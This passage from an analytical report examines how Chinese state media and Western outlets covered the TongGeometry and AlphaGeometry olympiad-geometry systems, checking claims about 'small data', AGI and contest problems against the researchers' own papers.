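| Data | A larger collection of theorems than earlier systems produced | "Small data, big task" | AlphaGeometry depends on large-scale synthetic data |
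| Rivals | Better than the previous state of the art on two test sets | Comparable with the most advanced systems abroad, and ahead in some respects | Fully surpasses DeepMind |

The last column may include wording that the researchers' institutions supplied, so the reporters weren't necessarily the source of every exaggeration.

### Song-Chun Zhu and the "Tong" systems

Song-Chun Zhu, the paper's last author, directs BIGAI. According to a 2026 BIGAI brochure, he earned his doctorate at Harvard, worked at Brown, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles, and became known for computer vision research. He returned to China in September 2020 to found the institute. He also heads two of the Peking University units that took part in the project, the School of Intelligence Science and Technology and the Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

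Many of Zhu's projects have "Tong" in their names, from the Chinese term for general artificial intelligence. In 2021 he started "Tong classes" for students at Peking and Tsinghua universities. In 2024 BIGAI released Tong Tong, an agent in the form of a little girl, which the brochure calls the world's first general intelligent agent. *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), an interview with Zhu for Tencent Technology, also lists an operating system called TongOS, a programming language called TongPL, and a "Tong brain" for controlling robots. TongGeometry's Chinese name, 通矩, combines "tong" with the word for a carpenter's square. Both state-media accounts end with a promise of more models in the "Tong" series.

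The series belongs to a research programme that Zhu offers as an alternative to ever larger language models. He told 晓静 that these models mostly process statistical associations in language, and that enlarging them won't by itself produce AGI. He compared it to giving someone a great many exam papers in advance, which doesn't give that person general ability. In his own framework, an agent needs three things:

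- a cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions
- a set of abilities, such as perception, language and movement
- a system of values, which determines the goals it pursues

Tong Tong is a prototype of such an agent. The team judges that some of Tong Tong's abilities have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old.

Zhu restated this position at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. In the published text of his speech, he describes intelligence as driven by internal values rather than as a passive fit to outside data. He recalls questioning "big data, big computing power and big models" in January 2025. Much of the speech is about politics and money. He argues that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington have promoted a race for AGI that draws the world's capital into American data centres, power grids and chip factories, and that the United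 States will keep what the money built even if the bubble bursts. In his view, China needs its own ideas about AGI and its own "narrative".

He also blames media hype for much of AI's effect on society so far. The complaint is awkward because the institute he directs had received hyped coverage of its geometry program six months earlier, though he may have had no part in it.

Most of the industry disagrees with Zhu about language models. 晓静 notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are still investing heavily in them, and that leading Chinese companies generally consider them the most efficient technology now available, even if they aren't the final form of AGI. The interviewer leaves open whether Zhu's approach is farsighted or an untested academic bet, since Tong Tong has not become a working business. TongGeometry has more definite results, but on a much narrower problem than the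 one Zhu wants to solve.

### Is it a general AI system?

The researchers' best argument that TongGeometry is more than a solver is that it proposes and solves problems by the same logic. Both tasks use the same engine and the same tree of drawing actions, and the generated problems also train the solver. Zhang and colleagues compare earlier systems to students and their own to a coach, who must know which problems are worth setting as well as how to solve them.

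Chi Zhang takes this idea further in 杨's article. Zhang calls the relation between building a statement and proving it a "duality", and finds aesthetic value in a statement that is much harder to prove than to construct. The theorem about the nine-point centre fits this description, but this gap in difficulty can't fully measure beauty, because a dull statement with a long, tedious proof would have a large gap too.

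TongGeometry was not the first program to both prove and propose theorems. Chou, Gao and Zhang's deductive database of 2000 proved and discovered theorems, and AlphaGeometry's developers used its engine to generate theorems with proofs. The TongGeometry paper states that AlphaGeometry uses "a data-driven method similar to ours". TongGeometry added a search for theorems that people would want to set in a contest. State media described it as the first system with both abilities, which is therefore reasonable only for problems of olympiad standard.

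The journal abstract is vaguer on this point, describing TongGeometry as "becoming an artificial intelligence system to achieve this dual capability". The sentence would read more naturally with "the first" in place of "an", so an editor or referee may have asked for a weaker claim.

Doing two related tasks in plane geometry doesn't make a system general, however. Zhu gave 晓静 three criteria for AGI, and TongGeometry doesn't meet them:

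- **Unlimited tasks.** An AGI should be able to go beyond preset tasks and closed settings. TongGeometry works only on plane geometry, and only after someone has translated the problem into its language.
- **Tasks of its own.** An AGI should form goals, plan its actions and adjust them to feedback. TongGeometry does generate new problems, which is the closest it comes to any of the three, but its developers fixed the procedure and people chose which problems to submit.
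- **Values.** An AGI should know why it does something and whether it should. TongGeometry favours symmetric figures because its developers built in that preference.

In the same interview, Zhu objected to the use of AGI as a marketing term. He said the industry's most obvious mistake was to treat progress in a limited ability as a sign that AGI was near. He was criticising companies that build language models, but his objection applies equally to press accounts of TongGeometry.

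The label "general AI system" may have come from BIGAI's name, which contains the Chinese words for general artificial intelligence. A reader could take it to mean a product of the institute's research programme, but Xinhua made that reading less plausible by adding "(AGI)" in its English version.

Yixin Zhu makes a weaker version of the claim, in which TongGeometry is an example of a path to AGI, not an AGI itself. This would be convincing only if the method worked outside geometry. The method depends on an engine that can derive every consequence of a figure and keep a complete record of the derivations. Other parts of mathematics have proof-checking programs, but few have an engine that can list everything worth knowing about an object in a reasonable time, and there is no such engine for ordinary life, where Zhu wants his agents to act.

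Xinhua also suggested uses in personalised education and in "Science Large Language Models". The suggestion about education has some basis, because Zhang and colleagues name education as one possible use in the journal abstract and mention that they have deployed a preliminary system based on TongGeometry. The abstract does not mention language models for science in general.

### What "small data" could mean

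"Small data" could refer to labelled data, to all training data, or to the human examples that guided the system.

Yixin Zhu explained the slogan in terms of labels. It is accurate in that sense, because backward tracing labels the training examples automatically. But the same is true of AlphaGeometry, and Trinh and colleagues put "without human demonstrations" in the title of their paper. AlphaGeometry's generator also used no statistics from human problems, while TongGeometry's did, so by this measure AlphaGeometry needed less human data.

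The slogan is wrong for training data as a whole, since TongGeometry's training problems came from a collection of 6.7 billion. Zhang and colleagues present the size of this collection as an achievement in the journal abstract. The state media nevertheless criticised AlphaGeometry for needing large-scale synthetic data, without mentioning that TongGeometry was trained on such data too.

The third sense is easier to defend, because the search produced about 34 million new problems for each of the 196 human ones. But people contributed much more than those examples. They also wrote the engine's rules, chose the drawing actions and built in the preference for symmetry. The two language models had already learned from human-written text before the team trained them on geometry.

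The slogan fits InternGeometry better, since Zhao and colleagues trained it on only 13,000 geometry examples. Even there, "small data" describes only the last stage of training, because the model had already gone through extensive general training.

The other half of the slogan, "big task", fits TongGeometry no better if it means a wide range of tasks, as Zhu's criteria for AGI suggest. Olympiad geometry is difficult but narrow, and TongGeometry's policy model learned it from millions of generated problems with their solutions. That is closer to what Zhu criticises than to what he recommends, and his comparison with exam papers applies to it too.

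TongGeometry can be connected more favourably with Zhu's ideas, because its engine has an explicit structure for reasoning and the language models only make suggestions within it. Zhu accepts that language models are useful tools, so using two of them in a geometry solver doesn't contradict his views. But much of the solver's score depends on the policy model, and general language models have since got full marks on an entire IMO paper. Olympiad mathematics is therefore a poor example of the limits of large language models.

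### Whether it "fully" surpasses DeepMind

TongGeometry outperformed the original AlphaGeometry on both test sets and on cheaper hardware, so a headline about beating AlphaGeometry would have been fair. But AlphaGeometry was two years old by January 2026, and DeepMind had already replaced it.

None of the articles in *Science and Technology Daily*, *China Daily* or the *South China Morning Post* mentions AlphaGeometry2, AlphaGeometry's successor, which Chervonyi and colleagues had described almost a year earlier. AlphaGeometry2 has the same score as TongGeometry on IMO-AG-30. The articles also omit DeepMind's general-purpose model, which had already reached gold-medal level on a full IMO paper.

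Both state-media accounts claim that TongGeometry is superior in "functional diversity" as well as performance. This is partly true, because TongGeometry proposes contest problems and DeepMind's geometry solvers don't. But AlphaGeometry2 can handle loci, sums of lengths and figures with no obvious order of construction. Each system has functions the other lacks, so "fully" is wrong on this point too.

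In 杨's article, Yixin Zhu said only that the system was comparable to the most advanced AI systems abroad, which is defensible for olympiad geometry. Zhu then placed TongGeometry ahead in "autonomously discovering scientific laws", a claim with much less support. The program has found known and possibly new theorems about triangles and circles, but a scientific law also has to agree with observation, and TongGeometry neither makes nor tests observations.

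Describing the result as a Chinese victory over American competitors also leaves out how international the work was. DeepMind is based in London, although its owner is American. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues thank Patrik Bak and Evan Chen for their help with the proposals, but neither appears in the press accounts. The preprint does show a little national rivalry, though. Its footnotes give the recent IMO placings of the Chinese and American teams, apparently to show how prestigious the two contests were.

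### The competition problems

The accounts of the contests differ more than anything else in the coverage:

| Account | What happened to the problems |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, text of the preprint | One selected in Beijing, two on the US shortlist |
| Zhang and colleagues, journal abstract | Three selected, "appearing in" a Chinese exam and a US olympiad |
| Peking University's reprint, opening | Three appeared in the Chinese exam and the US olympiad |
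| Peking University's reprint, later | One of four selected in Beijing, two of six on the US shortlist |
| 杨 | Three officially selected for the Beijing and US contests |
| China Daily | Three officially selected for a contest in Beijing |

The preprint's text matches the record. *Science and Technology Daily* named the right contests but reported shortlisting as selection. *China Daily* omitted the American contest and attributed its two problems to Beijing.

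China Daily also replaced the National High School Mathematics League with the "Chinese Mathematical Olympiad (Beijing District)", although the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad is a later stage of selection. Xinhua's version has the same two errors, so they didn't begin at China Daily. Somebody may have introduced them when shortening and translating the Chinese text.

The first exaggeration, however, was the researchers' own. Their abstract describes three problems as "appearing in" the contests, although one was used and two were only shortlisted. A reporter who read only the abstract would have had no reason to doubt it. Chik evidently read further, because her article opens with the same mistake but later gives the correct numbers. The headline still places the success at a "top US maths Olympiad", which used none of TongGeometry's problems.

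*Science and Technology Daily* added that this was the first time an AI's original problems had entered a high-level human contest, but GeoGen's earlier record contradicts this. The shorter version put the claim in its headline, where more people probably read it than any other statement about the project.

### How Western media covered AlphaGeometry

Coverage of AlphaGeometry in the United States had some of the same faults. In the *Fortune* article *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems*, Kahn (2024) connected the program with the industry's efforts to build AI that matches human abilities across many more tasks. He suggested that its combination of a neural network and explicit rules might be useful in fields "from physics to finance". Like the Chinese reporters, he quoted no independent expert.

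Kahn also made a serious mistake about the training data. He said the DeepMind team took questions from past IMOs and generated 100 million similar examples, but the team used no human-written problems. The error is as large as China Daily's about the contests, and it made DeepMind's method look more dependent on human work than it was.

A year later, Scientific American covered AlphaGeometry2 under the headline *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*. The program solved only geometry problems, and it had narrowly beaten the average gold medallist. The subheading, which puts the program at the level of gold-medal students, is more accurate.

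Exaggerated headlines, speculation about distant applications and errors of fact also appear in coverage outside China. Kahn, however, reported that DeepMind's researchers had acknowledged a weakness in AlphaGeometry, which was that many of its proofs were longer and less elegant than the best human ones. The *South China Morning Post* likewise printed the TongGeometry team's caveat about gold medallists, but *Science and Technology Daily* and Xinhua reported no limitations.

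The other difference is that Kahn wrote about competition between companies, naming OpenAI and Anthropic, while Chinese state media presented TongGeometry as evidence of the "superiority" of domestic technology. The *South China Morning Post* made a similar national comparison in July 2026, when Richard Chen reported that a model from China's Xiaohongshu had earned a perfect IMO score. The subheading compared that score with the 35 points out of 42 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned a year earlier, on a different set of problems.
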